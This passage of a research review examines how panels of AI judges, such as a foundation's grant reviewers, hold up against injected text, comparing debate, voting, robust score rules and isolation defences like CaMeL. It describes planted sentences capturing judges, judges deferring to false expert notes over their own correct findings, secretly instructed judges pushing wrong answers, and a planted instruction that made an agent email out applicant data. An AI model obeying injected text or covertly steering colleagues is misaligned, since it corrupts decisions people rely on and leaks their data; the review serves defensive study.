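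The questions covered commonsense reasoning, moral judgment and factual knowledge. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. In each debate the agents spoke in a fixed order for three turns and then voted, with up to two more turns if they tied. For the baseline, the researchers gave the passage to as many copies of the same model as in the debate, collected three separate answers, and counted the votes.

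The experiments used only passages that two models had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer, and these were unusually effective. On the moral questions, they lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 points for the full collection. Irrelevant passages mostly did little harm, and rewriting a false claim as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda made little difference.

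With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the plain vote. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. The two clean agents could have outvoted the misled one, but debate gave it a chance to persuade one of them.

When two or three agents were misled, debate usually did better than the plain vote. GLM and gpt-oss gained up to 24 points. Llama gained only on the moral questions and, when all three agents were misled, on the factual ones. On the commonsense questions, it stayed 7 points below the plain vote.

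The benefit of debate is harder to explain when all three agents have read the same false passage, since none of them has better information to share. Each debater answered several times, while each voter in the baseline answered once, so part of the gain may come from the chance to reconsider. The recovery was also far from complete, since debates in which every agent had read the passage ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

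The foundation's three judges all receive the same file, as in the condition where debate did best. If the foundation withheld the raw file from two of them, only one judge would read the hidden sentence, and a plain vote would look safer.

However, unlike an instruction, a false passage gives a misled agent an argument it can repeat to its colleagues, and it doesn't look like an attempt to take control. The experiment is therefore a better model of a proposal with fabricated results than of one with a hidden order to recommend funding.

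### Frequent dissent and the last word

The misled agents influenced the group mainly by disagreeing often. They gave the intended wrong answer at the start of 30–64% of debates. A misled agent then disagreed with a given colleague 50–93% of the time, compared with 7–39% for a clean agent. An average of 0.17 to 0.53 agents per debate switched to the misled agent's answer, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for a clean agent's answer. But when a colleague disagreed with them, clean agents were no more likely to adopt its answer if it was misled than if it was clean. Between the first and second turns, they were less likely to adopt a misled colleague's answer, partly because a clean colleague who disagreed usually had the right one.

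The trained attacker in the previous section gained most of its influence from better wording, but Becker and colleagues' misled agents had no such training. A judge compromised by a hidden sentence would probably be more like those agents.

Clean agents were not very good at correcting misled ones either. In five-agent debates on the commonsense questions, only 10–36% of the misled agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Clean majorities won mostly by outvoting the others, which they could have done without discussion. Still, true information spread better than false information on the same kind of question. In groups of three, giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25–28% of the damage of misleading all three.

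Speaking order had a large effect. When the misled agent spoke last, clean agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer in the next turn 24–62% of the time, compared with 0–17% when it spoke first. Some of this gap may come from how the rate is calculated. If the misled agent speaks first, the clean agents can read its answer before giving their own, so those that still disagree at the end of the turn have already rejected it once, whereas if it speaks last, they have not yet had a chance to respond.

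Becker and colleagues also tested a rule that makes the last speaker's answer the group's answer, which gives that speaker even more power. With one misled agent, voting at the end of the debate beat this rule by 6 to 13 points on the moral questions and, for gpt-oss, on the commonsense ones. Most of the difference came from debates in which the misled agent spoke last. When all three agents were misled, letting the last speaker decide was about as good as voting or better, perhaps because that agent had read the whole exchange.

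The foundation doesn't know which judge will follow the hidden sentence, so it can't arrange for that judge to speak first. It can avoid letting the last speaker decide, or have the judges write at the same time, as in one version of ChatEval. Becker and colleagues didn't test simultaneous debate or a speaking order that changed from turn to turn.

### Panels of judges with no attacker

In Becker and colleagues' debates without false passages, discussion made no clear difference to accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons with the plain vote. It used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote. The accuracy result matters because a foundation might accept some extra risk from injected text if discussion made judges much more accurate in ordinary use.

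Small judges did worse when they debated. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave models of up to 14 billion parameters a reference answer and had them decide whether a student model's answer was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best plain vote among three judges was right 89.61% of the time. In debates, three judges criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds and took a majority vote if they still disagreed. Every debate scored below its strongest member. The best debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, reached 87.04%, against 87.81% for one copy alone. The best debate among different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member.

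Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that was right. They compared each debate with its best single judge, not with a vote among the same three judges. This matters little when the judges are copies of one model, because a vote among near-identical judges should score about the same as one of them. In the mixed panel, the weaker judges might have lowered the score of a plain vote too.

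Open-ended judging might give judges more to discuss, but it also makes their verdicts harder to check. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured consistency instead of correctness. They asked judges to compare pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed with the order. They also checked whether each judge's preferences fitted into a single ranking. Panels of three different models that voted without discussion were 2–15% less inconsistent than their best member.

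ChatEval debates usually had the opposite effect. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4% when the answers differed clearly in quality, and from 38.6% to 65.1% when they were close. The larger Qwen3-30B also became less consistent when the answers differed clearly, but when they were close, its share of inconsistent pairs fell from 64.9% to 51.8%. Changing the number of rounds, the personas or the speaking order did not make debate better than a single judge.

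Each panel also combined three different models, while each debate used copies of one model with different personas, so the mix of models may explain part of the difference in results. The result does not necessarily conflict with the small gain in agreement with human annotators that ChatEval reported, because a judge can agree with people slightly more often while being less consistent.

### A shared cue and a final judge

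In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to injected text. They compared a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers before and after a change to the prompt that should not have affected the verdict. In one test they added a sentence claiming that most people preferred one of the answers. In others they swapped the answers' order, lengthened one answer without improving it, or asked the judge to reason through the task before looking at the answers.

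In the debates, a judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it and the judge then decided whether to change it. After one exchange, the judge's verdicts were less consistent for every pairing of models and every change to the prompt. Consistency fell by 1 to 10 points for the claim about popularity and by 2 to 20 points for the other changes. It did not recover significantly after two more rounds, and larger models were also affected.

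Every participant saw the altered prompt. Becker and colleagues found that debate usually helped in that situation, while Ma and colleagues found that it hurt. Much of the conflict may arise because Becker's team counted correct answers, whereas Ma's team counted verdicts that stayed the same. Ma's team also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, so two debates about an identical prompt might end differently by chance, which would lower consistency without increasing bias.

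Ma and colleagues got a different result when they used a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers. They measured how often GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped. On one set of questions, the rate was 79% for the model alone, 65% after three rounds with a copy of itself and 83% after three rounds with the modified critic. One participant unaffected by the cue may therefore help more than additional participants that have all been exposed to it.

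A final judge that read several independent verdicts did better than the debates. Its consistency was typically within 2% of a single judge's, and it was sometimes less sensitive to order when it read more verdicts. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that combining separate opinions was safer than letting judges respond to each other.

The final judge may do worse if the opinions it reads come from a debate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a model read the full log of a debate and could overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and it made the panel slightly less accurate. By contrast, the coordinating model in Liu and colleagues' test protected the right answer from three colluding agents. The honest agents in that test had mostly kept their original answers, so the coordinating model still had a real disagreement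 to assess.

### How discussion removes disagreement

A split vote can be a sign to the foundation that something is wrong with a proposal. If A recommends funding and B and C reject it, a person can look at the file. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* reports that debate can remove this signal. Seven judges from seven providers assessed 600 pieces of code whose correctness the researchers could check by running tests. The judges were unanimous on only 25% of the cases when they voted blind, but one round of debate eliminated the disagreement.

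In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) examined whether such agreement has any value. They compared debates among three copies of a small open model with a control in which each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. This control separates the influence of the other copies from the benefit of extra rounds, which Becker and colleagues' baseline could not do.

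Three rounds of debate improved on the initial majority vote by about one point for two models and by a statistically inconclusive half a point for the third. But debate also increased the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with the control. After twelve rounds, on questions where the copies had initially disagreed, three debaters provided as much independent information as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone.

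Discussion usually strengthened the view that already had the most support. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. A lone captured judge would therefore usually lose, as it would in a plain vote. But if the hidden sentence captured two judges, discussion would probably persuade the third, and the foundation would see no dissent to prompt a closer look.

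Many answer changes seemed to happen before an agent wrote any reasons. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answers that would change in debate had already changed at this point, compared with 22% in the control. Messages containing only another agent's reasoning moved the model about twice as much as messages containing only the answer. A judge that justifies siding with A in detail may therefore have been influenced by A's argument before it wrote its own reasons.

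### Judges that can check the facts

The foundation might hope that B would resist A's opinion if it could verify A's claims. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave single judges tools to inspect files, query databases and run code while deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. They then added one sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's verdict without that sentence.

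The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. It affected all four judges on all five sets of tasks. In 67–75% of the two Claude judges' errors of this kind, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. These two judges were also more likely to defer to the note when they investigated for longer. The smaller open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

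The note came from a supposed expert, whereas B would be reading another model's opinion. Brown and colleagues varied the source in a separate test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the errors in a failed attempt at a task. Claims attributed to an earlier AI judge had a substantial influence, but less than claims attributed to an expert. Confident wording increased the effect, and asking the model to check for an error had much less influence than asserting that the error was there. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

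The note was most effective in the system prompt or in a message at the end, and about half as effective in the middle of the record the judge was inspecting. Debate software that pastes one judge's opinion at the end of another's prompt may therefore be putting it in one of the most influential positions.

On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work. It would then be harder for an applicant to get a weak proposal funded than for a rival to get a good one rejected.

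Deferring sometimes helped. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong by itself, the note pointed to the right verdict and corrected 30% of its errors, while false notes overturned 18% of its correct verdicts. A judge that always ignored its colleagues would lose those corrections, although Brown and colleagues attribute only about a third of them to better investigation.

### Judges that hardly change their minds

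Discussion does not always produce conformity. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), two or three newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 political and social questions with no correct answer. Between 92.2% and 96.6% of the final choices matched the initial ones. Instructions to be friendly or hostile changed how much agreement the models expressed, but rarely changed their choices.

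If uncertainty alone made models conform, they should have changed their positions more on questions like these. But models may have settled positions on political issues from their training, while they have none on an unfamiliar grant proposal. Committee members who agreed from the start would also have had little reason to switch. Qian also gave nobody a misleading document or an order to win.

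Qian's models could also be harder to sway because they are newer than those in most of the other experiments. In that case, a captured judge would sway the others less during discussion, but they would also be less able to correct it. The panel's verdict would then depend mostly on how many judges the hidden sentence had captured before the discussion.

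## What probability theory says about panels under attack

Suppose the hidden sentence has a 20% chance of capturing each of the foundation's three judges, and that any judge it doesn't capture rejects the weak proposal. If the captures are independent, a majority vote approves the proposal 10.4% of the time. With nine judges, that drops to 2.0%. But if the sentence captures either every judge or none, the panel approves the proposal 20% of the time, however many judges it has.

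### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for large panels goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, that each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this probability approaches certainty.

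If the members of a panel are wrong more often than right, a larger panel does worse. When the injected sentence sways each judge 70% of the time, the majority vote fails in 78.4% of cases with three judges and 90.1% with nine. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) estimates that only the proprietary judges were right more than half the time under the strongest attack, though it counts any large change of score as a failure.

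Independence is harder to secure. Judges who never confer may still not vote independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who don't influence each other can have causes in common, such as the same evidence or training, that push their votes in the same direction. For the foundation's judges, one such cause is the shared file.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) consider an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have wrongly voted to acquit. The observer would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption that jurors vote independently, the first ten votes wouldn't help predict the eleventh. When jurors share their evidence, adding more of them cancels out individual misreadings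 but doesn't improve the evidence. Dietrich and List proved that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that an ideal reader would draw the right conclusion from that evidence.

An ideal reader would recognise a hidden sentence as an attempt to rig the review and wouldn't be misled. The sentence instead breaks the proof's assumption that each juror is more likely than not to read any given evidence as the ideal reader would. A later theorem in the encyclopedia relaxes this assumption by allowing for evidence that most jurors misread. If one in five injected texts misleads most judges and the rest mislead hardly any, a very large panel will fail about one time in five.

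### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes measures how much information a panel loses when its judges make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of *n* judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

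For independent judges the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven developers, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would raise that number toward a limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

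Kohli's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be debatable, since the annotators were often split. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

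Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the reliable ones recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

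*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar problem when judges chose the better of two answers. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth 3.5 independent votes. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, more often than the small ones, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 votes. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and a small open one was 0.07.

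A panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily the better choice for the foundation. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones, the panel was worth 3.8 votes and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier judges were worth only 1.4 votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Voting can still help when the effective number is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product descriptions with three prompts each. These 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes, yet their majority was more accurate than any of them alone.

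The average correlation can fall while the panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key on up to 20% of their items so that a group of judges with a common weakness would be wrong together on those items. The majority became less reliable, but the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An injection that captured only some kinds of judge could have the same effect, and the foundation might mistake the new figures for healthy diversity.

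All these correlations come from ordinary mistakes. Errors under attack could be more correlated, because one person wrote one text to fool every judge, or less correlated, if the text exploits a quirk of a single model. The closest measurements concern safeguards against jailbreaks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test in which one attacker adapted to seven defences around the same model. The defences' failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, at 0.30 to 0.75. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes much of this kind of correlation to some requests being easier to get past any defence. Allowing for that removed 71% of the association between most of the safeguards it tested.

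Defences around one model may fail together more often than separate judges do, so these figures can't simply replace Kohli's 0.391. The foundation could measure its own *r* by giving all its judges the same injected proposals and recording which judges fail on each.

### When judges give scores

A single captured judge can do much more damage under some rules for combining a panel's scores than under others. Suppose five judges score the proposal out of ten and give it 3, 3, 3, 4 and 10, where the 10 comes from a captured judge. The mean is 4.6 and the median, the middle score, is 3. If the captured judge had also given a 3, the mean would have been 3.2 and the median still 3. If a foundation funds every proposal scoring above 4.5, the attacker needs to capture only one of these judges when the foundation uses the mean, but three when it uses the median.

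The median does not protect against a text that raises every score a little. If the hidden sentence adds one point to all five scores, the mean and the median both rise by one. The attacks on GPT-5 in RobustJudge suggest that small rises like this may be the more realistic danger with strong judges.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, studied this choice of rule mathematically. In their model, judge *i* usually gives a score that is right on average, but with probability αᵢ gives a corrupted score that can come from any distribution at all. If *y* is the true score and μᵢ is the average corrupted score of judge *i*, the expected mean of *N* judges is

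$$y + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,(\mu_i - y)$$

In the abstract on the conference website, Acharya and colleagues say the mean has "unbounded bias from even a single corrupted judge". This is true only if a corrupted judge can return any number. Their proof offsets the division by *N* by placing the corrupted score further from the truth as the panel grows. On a scale from 1 to 10, no score can be more than 9 points from the truth, so one corrupted judge can shift the mean by at most 9/*N* points, which is 3 points on a panel of three and 1 point on a panel of nine. A 3-point shift could still get a bad proposal funded, but larger panels reduce the maximum shift, and software that rejects scores outside the scale is enough to keep it bounded.

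The proposed alternative, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the geometric median. When each judge scores several criteria, its scores form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With only one criterion, it is the ordinary median. If fewer than half the judges are corrupted (at most one on a panel of three), they can move the geometric median only a limited distance, however extreme their scores.

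Acharya and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error that holds only with a certain probability. For three independent judges, the highest probability their formula can guarantee is 31%. For three judges as correlated as the ones they tested, the formula gives no guarantee. They acknowledge that this part of the theory is informative only for larger panels.

In their experiments, 13 open models scored answers from three collections, and the researchers replaced up to half of the scores with corrupted ones. The most dramatic result came from replacing 40% of the scores with values far outside the scale, which made the typical error of the mean about 540 times that of RoPoLL. But RoPoLL's own error was 9.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is worse than any set of valid scores could produce. Discarding the impossible scores would have worked better than either rule.

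The other corruptions stayed within the scale. When each corrupted score was set at random to the minimum or the maximum on every criterion, RoPoLL's error on one panel was 19% lower than the mean's. When the researchers used all zeros or the mirror image of the true score, the two rules differed by at most 0.3 points on the panel they examined most closely. Of these corruptions, the mirror image most resembles an injection because it turns a bad proposal's score into a good one, although it hardly changes a middling score. With no corruption, RoPoLL was only slightly worse than the mean, with an error up to 6.4% higher.

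In these experiments, the researchers altered the scores after the judges had given them. The judges read no injected text and didn't confer. Acharya and colleagues exclude debate from their analysis because it makes judges depend on one another by design.

### A three-judge model

Models can add discussion to the jury theorem by letting some voters copy others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which every other voter adopts an opinion leader's view with some probability. A captured judge who argues for the attacker is such a leader, although nobody knows beforehand which judge will be captured.

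The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. The injected text captures each of three judges independently with probability *h*, and a captured judge votes for the attacker's proposal while a clean judge votes against it. Under plain voting, the panel fails if the text captures at least two judges:

$$V = 3h^2(1-h) + h^3$$

Now let the judges discuss the proposal once before voting. If only one is captured, it wins over each of the two clean judges with probability 0.25. It needs just one of them for a majority, so its chance of turning the panel is

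$$A = 1 - 0.75^2 = 0.4375$$

If two judges are captured, the lone clean judge wins back each of them with the same probability, so its chance *R* of rescuing the panel is also 0.4375. If all three are captured, nobody objects and the panel fails. The probability of failure after discussion is therefore

$$D = 3h(1-h)^2 A + 3h^2(1-h)(1-R) + h^3$$

At *h* = 0.2, the text captures exactly one judge 38.4% of the time, two judges 9.6% of the time and all three 0.8% of the time. Plain voting fails when at least two judges are captured, which happens 10.4% of the time. Discussion corrects the verdict in some panels with two captured judges but corrupts it in many more panels with one, so the failure rate rises to 23.0%. At *h* = 0.7, a lone clean judge is more common than a lone captured one, and discussion reduces the failure rate from 78.4% to 67.4%.

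Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the advantage changes sides:

$$D - V = 3h(1-h)\,\bigl[(1-h)A - hR\bigr]$$

The two designs do equally well when the bracket is zero, which happens at

$$h = \frac{A}{A+R}$$

Plain voting is safer than discussion below this crossover value and less safe above it. The crossover is at 50% when captured and clean judges are equally persuasive. If a clean judge won back each captured judge with probability 0.4 instead of 0.25, *R* would be 0.64 and the crossover would fall to about 41%.

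Discussion raises the failure rate by the largest factor when the judges are hard to capture. An *h* of 0.02 is close to the highest rate at which a planted note reversed the verdicts of Subramanian's frontier judges. At that rate, plain voting fails 0.12% of the time, a single judge 2%, and a panel that discusses 2.6%. The discussing panel does worse than a single judge because each additional judge gives the attacker another chance to capture an advocate, and one advocate turns the panel 44% of the time.

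The model so far assumes independent capture. If the text captures either all three judges or none, they never disagree about the proposal, and both designs fail with probability *h*. A mixture lies between these extremes. Suppose the judges share the same fate with probability *r* and otherwise meet independent ones. Then *r* is also the correlation between any two judges' captures, and Kohli's 0.391 can serve as an example:

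| How the text captures judges | Voting, *h* = 0.2 | Discussion, *h* = 0.2 | Voting, *h* = 0.7 | Discussion, *h* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 23.0% | 78.4% | 67.4% |
| With correlation 0.391 | 14.2% | 21.8% | 75.1% | 68.4% |
| All or none | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |

In this mixture, shared capture narrows the gap between the designs without moving the crossover. At low capture rates, it also removes much of the benefit of voting. Other patterns with the same average correlation could give different results, as the experiment with the changed answer key suggests.

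The model is biased against discussion in one respect, because the two clean judges never talk the captured one out of its verdict. Suppose each clean judge can also do so with probability 0.25, all the judges change their minds at the same time, and two captured judges have the same power over a clean one. The failure rate after discussion is then 18.3% at *h* = 0.2 and 71.5% at *h* = 0.7. Discussion still hurts in the first case and helps in the second, but by less.

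### Theories of debate

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a more general result about debates without an attacker. It models agents that update their beliefs by treating each other's answers as evidence. Under a symmetry condition, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning its expected value stays the same from one round to the next. Debate then adds nothing on average, and any gain over a single agent comes from the vote. In the paper's experiments with five agents, average accuracy stayed nearly the same across rounds.

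Debate can harm a panel even when it doesn't change the average judge's accuracy. Suppose three judges each have a 20% chance of backing the attacker, both before and after discussion, and they talk until they all agree. Their shared verdict is then wrong 20% of the time, whereas a majority vote before the discussion would have been wrong only 10.4% of the time if their errors were independent. The panel does worse because discussion has replaced three separate opinions with one.

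*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who found conditions under which debate beats the initial majority vote. The two theorems rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. Debate helps only if right answers spread more readily than wrong ones or the wrong side starts with the majority. The encyclopedia suggests that deliberation usually improves people's judgment because they share information others lack. The foundation's judges have all read the same proposal, so they have less to share.

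### Which inputs anyone has measured

Researchers have measured *h* for many single judges, with results on both sides of the crossover. The persuasion probability of 0.25 is an assumption. It falls within the wide range of adoption rates that Becker and colleagues measured for agents misled by false passages, but nobody has measured *A* and *R* for judges captured by injected text.

Joint capture is the least certain input. Maloyan and Namiot's pooled transfer rates suggest that judges are captured almost independently, while the tests of layered safeguards point to strong correlation. Becker and colleagues controlled how many agents read a false passage, but not how many it misled. Their results still resemble the crossover, because debate helped only when most of the agents had read the passage.

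Their results contradict the model in one respect. Some panels did better after debate even though every agent had read the false passage, whereas in the model three captured judges never recover. If such a panel had a 10% chance of recovering through discussion, the all-or-none case at *h* = 0.2 would fail 18% of the time with discussion and 20% with plain voting.

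## Trials of isolation between judges and from the raw text

The failure rates in the three-judge model depend on how often the hidden sentence captures a judge and how easily the judges sway each other. The foundation can change both by restricting what each judge reads. It can stop the judges from reading each other's opinions, let them exchange only scores or fixed fields, or give the raw proposal to one reader that writes a structured record for the rest.

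| Restriction | Common exposure | Copying | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges don't read each other | Still open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Judges exchange only scores or fixed fields | Still open | Blocked if no field takes free text | Weaker, since a bare score can still sway a judge |
| Only one reader sees the raw proposal | Blocked for the judges, open for the reader | Blocked if no field takes free text | Still open, because a false record can mislead every judge |

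### Committees that vote without conferring

When judges can't read each other's responses, the hidden sentence has to sway a majority of them directly. Maloyan and Namiot tested this with committees of three, five and seven models. The committees decided verdicts by majority vote and scores by median, and needed at least 60% agreement to reach a decision. Depending on the attack, 15.3–26.8% of attempts succeeded against mixed committees of five and 10.2–19.3% against mixed committees of seven. The genetic search was the most effective attack on both. It succeeded 39.4% of the time against committees of three, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan's doctoral thesis.

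The thesis reports a benefit of 47–55 percentage points from the larger committees, compared with Gemma-3-4B, the easiest judge to attack. The genetic search succeeded against a single Claude 3 Opus judge 42.9% of the time, so a foundation already using Claude would have gained only 16–24 points.

Even this may be too generous, because the single-judge rates also count two-point changes in score, while the committee rates may count only changed verdicts. If the committee of five consisted of the study's five judges, and the search captured each one independently at the single-judge rates, it would capture a majority about 66% of the time, far more than the reported 26.8%. The same calculation with the lower rates for changed verdicts gives roughly 20–30%, which is much closer to the reported figure. If the committee rates do count only changed verdicts, the comparable rate for Claude is 24.1%,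 and the committee of five was no safer than Claude alone.

The result for the committee of seven is also hard to interpret. Four votes out of seven is only 57%, which falls short under the agreement rule, so an attacker needed five votes. Some of the improvement over five judges may come from that rule. The study names only five judges, so the identity of the other two is unclear.

The thesis also mentions preliminary experiments in which committees from a single model family gained substantially less, though it gives no figure. It attributes the smaller gain to correlated errors.

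All seven judges on a committee must read every proposal, and the agreement rule leaves some proposals undecided when the judges honestly disagree. The judges also can't correct each other, so the foundation needs to know how many mistakes discussion would have fixed.

### Counting moves and ignoring arguments

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, let judges argue but kept the arguments out of the final decision. Three models (Gemma-3-27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano) each proposed an answer, then spent two rounds making new proposals, challenging other answers or conceding to them. Stan and Napoletano then chose the final answer with a fixed rule based only on which models had supported or opposed each answer. This leaves no final judge like D for a copied instruction to take over.

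The rule gives each judge a weight based on its record on about 25 questions with known answers. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and one vote per judge, the weight of judge *i* is

$$w_i = \log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i}$$

where *μᵢ* is the estimated probability that the judge is right. A judge that is right 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.41. One that is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so its support counts against an answer. If two such judges recommend funding and the 60% judge recommends rejection, funding scores −2.77 and rejection 0.41, and the panel rejects the proposal despite the two-to-one vote.

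To test this, the researchers gave one or two of the three seats to models with secret instructions to argue for the most defensible wrong answer, support their allies and blend in. On true-or-false claims, a simple majority vote of the judges' final positions was right 73.4% of the time without an attack, 57.3% with one corrupted judge and 36.9% with two. The most detailed version of the rule, which also learns what kind of mistakes each judge makes, was right 81.2% of the time with one corrupted judge and 89.2% with two. It did better with two because a reliably wrong judge's votes are useful when counted in reverse.

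Most of the protection came from knowing each judge's record. An ordinary logistic regression given the same moves and labelled questions scored 81.4% and 86.5% on the true-or-false claims, and it beat the new rule on a set of four-option questions. A version of the rule that weighted all judges equally fell to 20.5% with two corrupted judges.

Ignoring the arguments helped on some question sets and hurt on others. With one corrupted judge, a simple majority vote, which ignored the arguments, scored 44.2% on biomedical questions, while a stronger model that read and combined the arguments scored 38.0%. On the four-option questions, the majority vote scored 67.1% and the stronger model scored 73.3%.

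Isolating the final count didn't protect the judges from each other's arguments, which they read in full. Honest judges changed their answers when corrupted ones challenged them together. With two corrupted judges, a simpler version of the rule was right 93.3% of the time when it used only the first-round answers and about 73.6% when it used the whole debate. The foundation could go further and let judges see only each other's moves. This would probably weaken persuasion without stopping it, since in experiments by Batra and colleagues a bare answer swayed a model about half as much as the reasoning behind it.

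Without an attacker, the later rounds corrected 17 more final decisions than they spoiled across 4,500 true-or-false trials. On the four-option questions, discussion fixed 1.61 answers for every one it spoiled, compared with 1.10 on the true-or-false claims. A foundation that only needs a yes or no may therefore lose few corrections by skipping discussion, but it would lose more if its judges had to choose among several options.

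The weights are less useful against a hidden sentence than these results suggest. Stan and Napoletano's corrupted judges misbehaved on every question, including the ones used to set the weights. Judge A, by contrast, would be reliable on ordinary proposals and fail only when a file contained text that worked on it, so it would still have a good record at the crucial vote. The researchers acknowledge that a judge that turns hostile after calibration keeps its weight until someone refits the rule. They also found that moderate corruption that moved between judges defeated every method that relied on the debate record, and different hidden sentences might well corrupt different judges.

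### Keeping data out of instructions

CaMeL, a defence for single agents introduced in 2025, uses two models to separate instructions from data. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted material and returns values for the program to use. Injected text can therefore corrupt a value but can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from.

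In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this protection can fail when protected agents work together. They asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted its summary, including the planted instruction, into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planning model treated the message as its user's request and added an email step, so the agent leaked the data. Debate software that pastes judge A's opinion into judge B's prompt creates the same vulnerability.

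Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and named values, which only the program and the quarantined model can open. The software blocks a call if anything in the instruction depends on what a tool returned. So the coordinator can tell the notification agent to send "the provided content", but can't put the content in the instruction.

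Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. All the successes against separately protected agents came from data entering another agent's instructions. Results varied widely between models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, so they were too weak to test what Multi-CaMeL adds for GPT-5.5. The team warns that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on that model.

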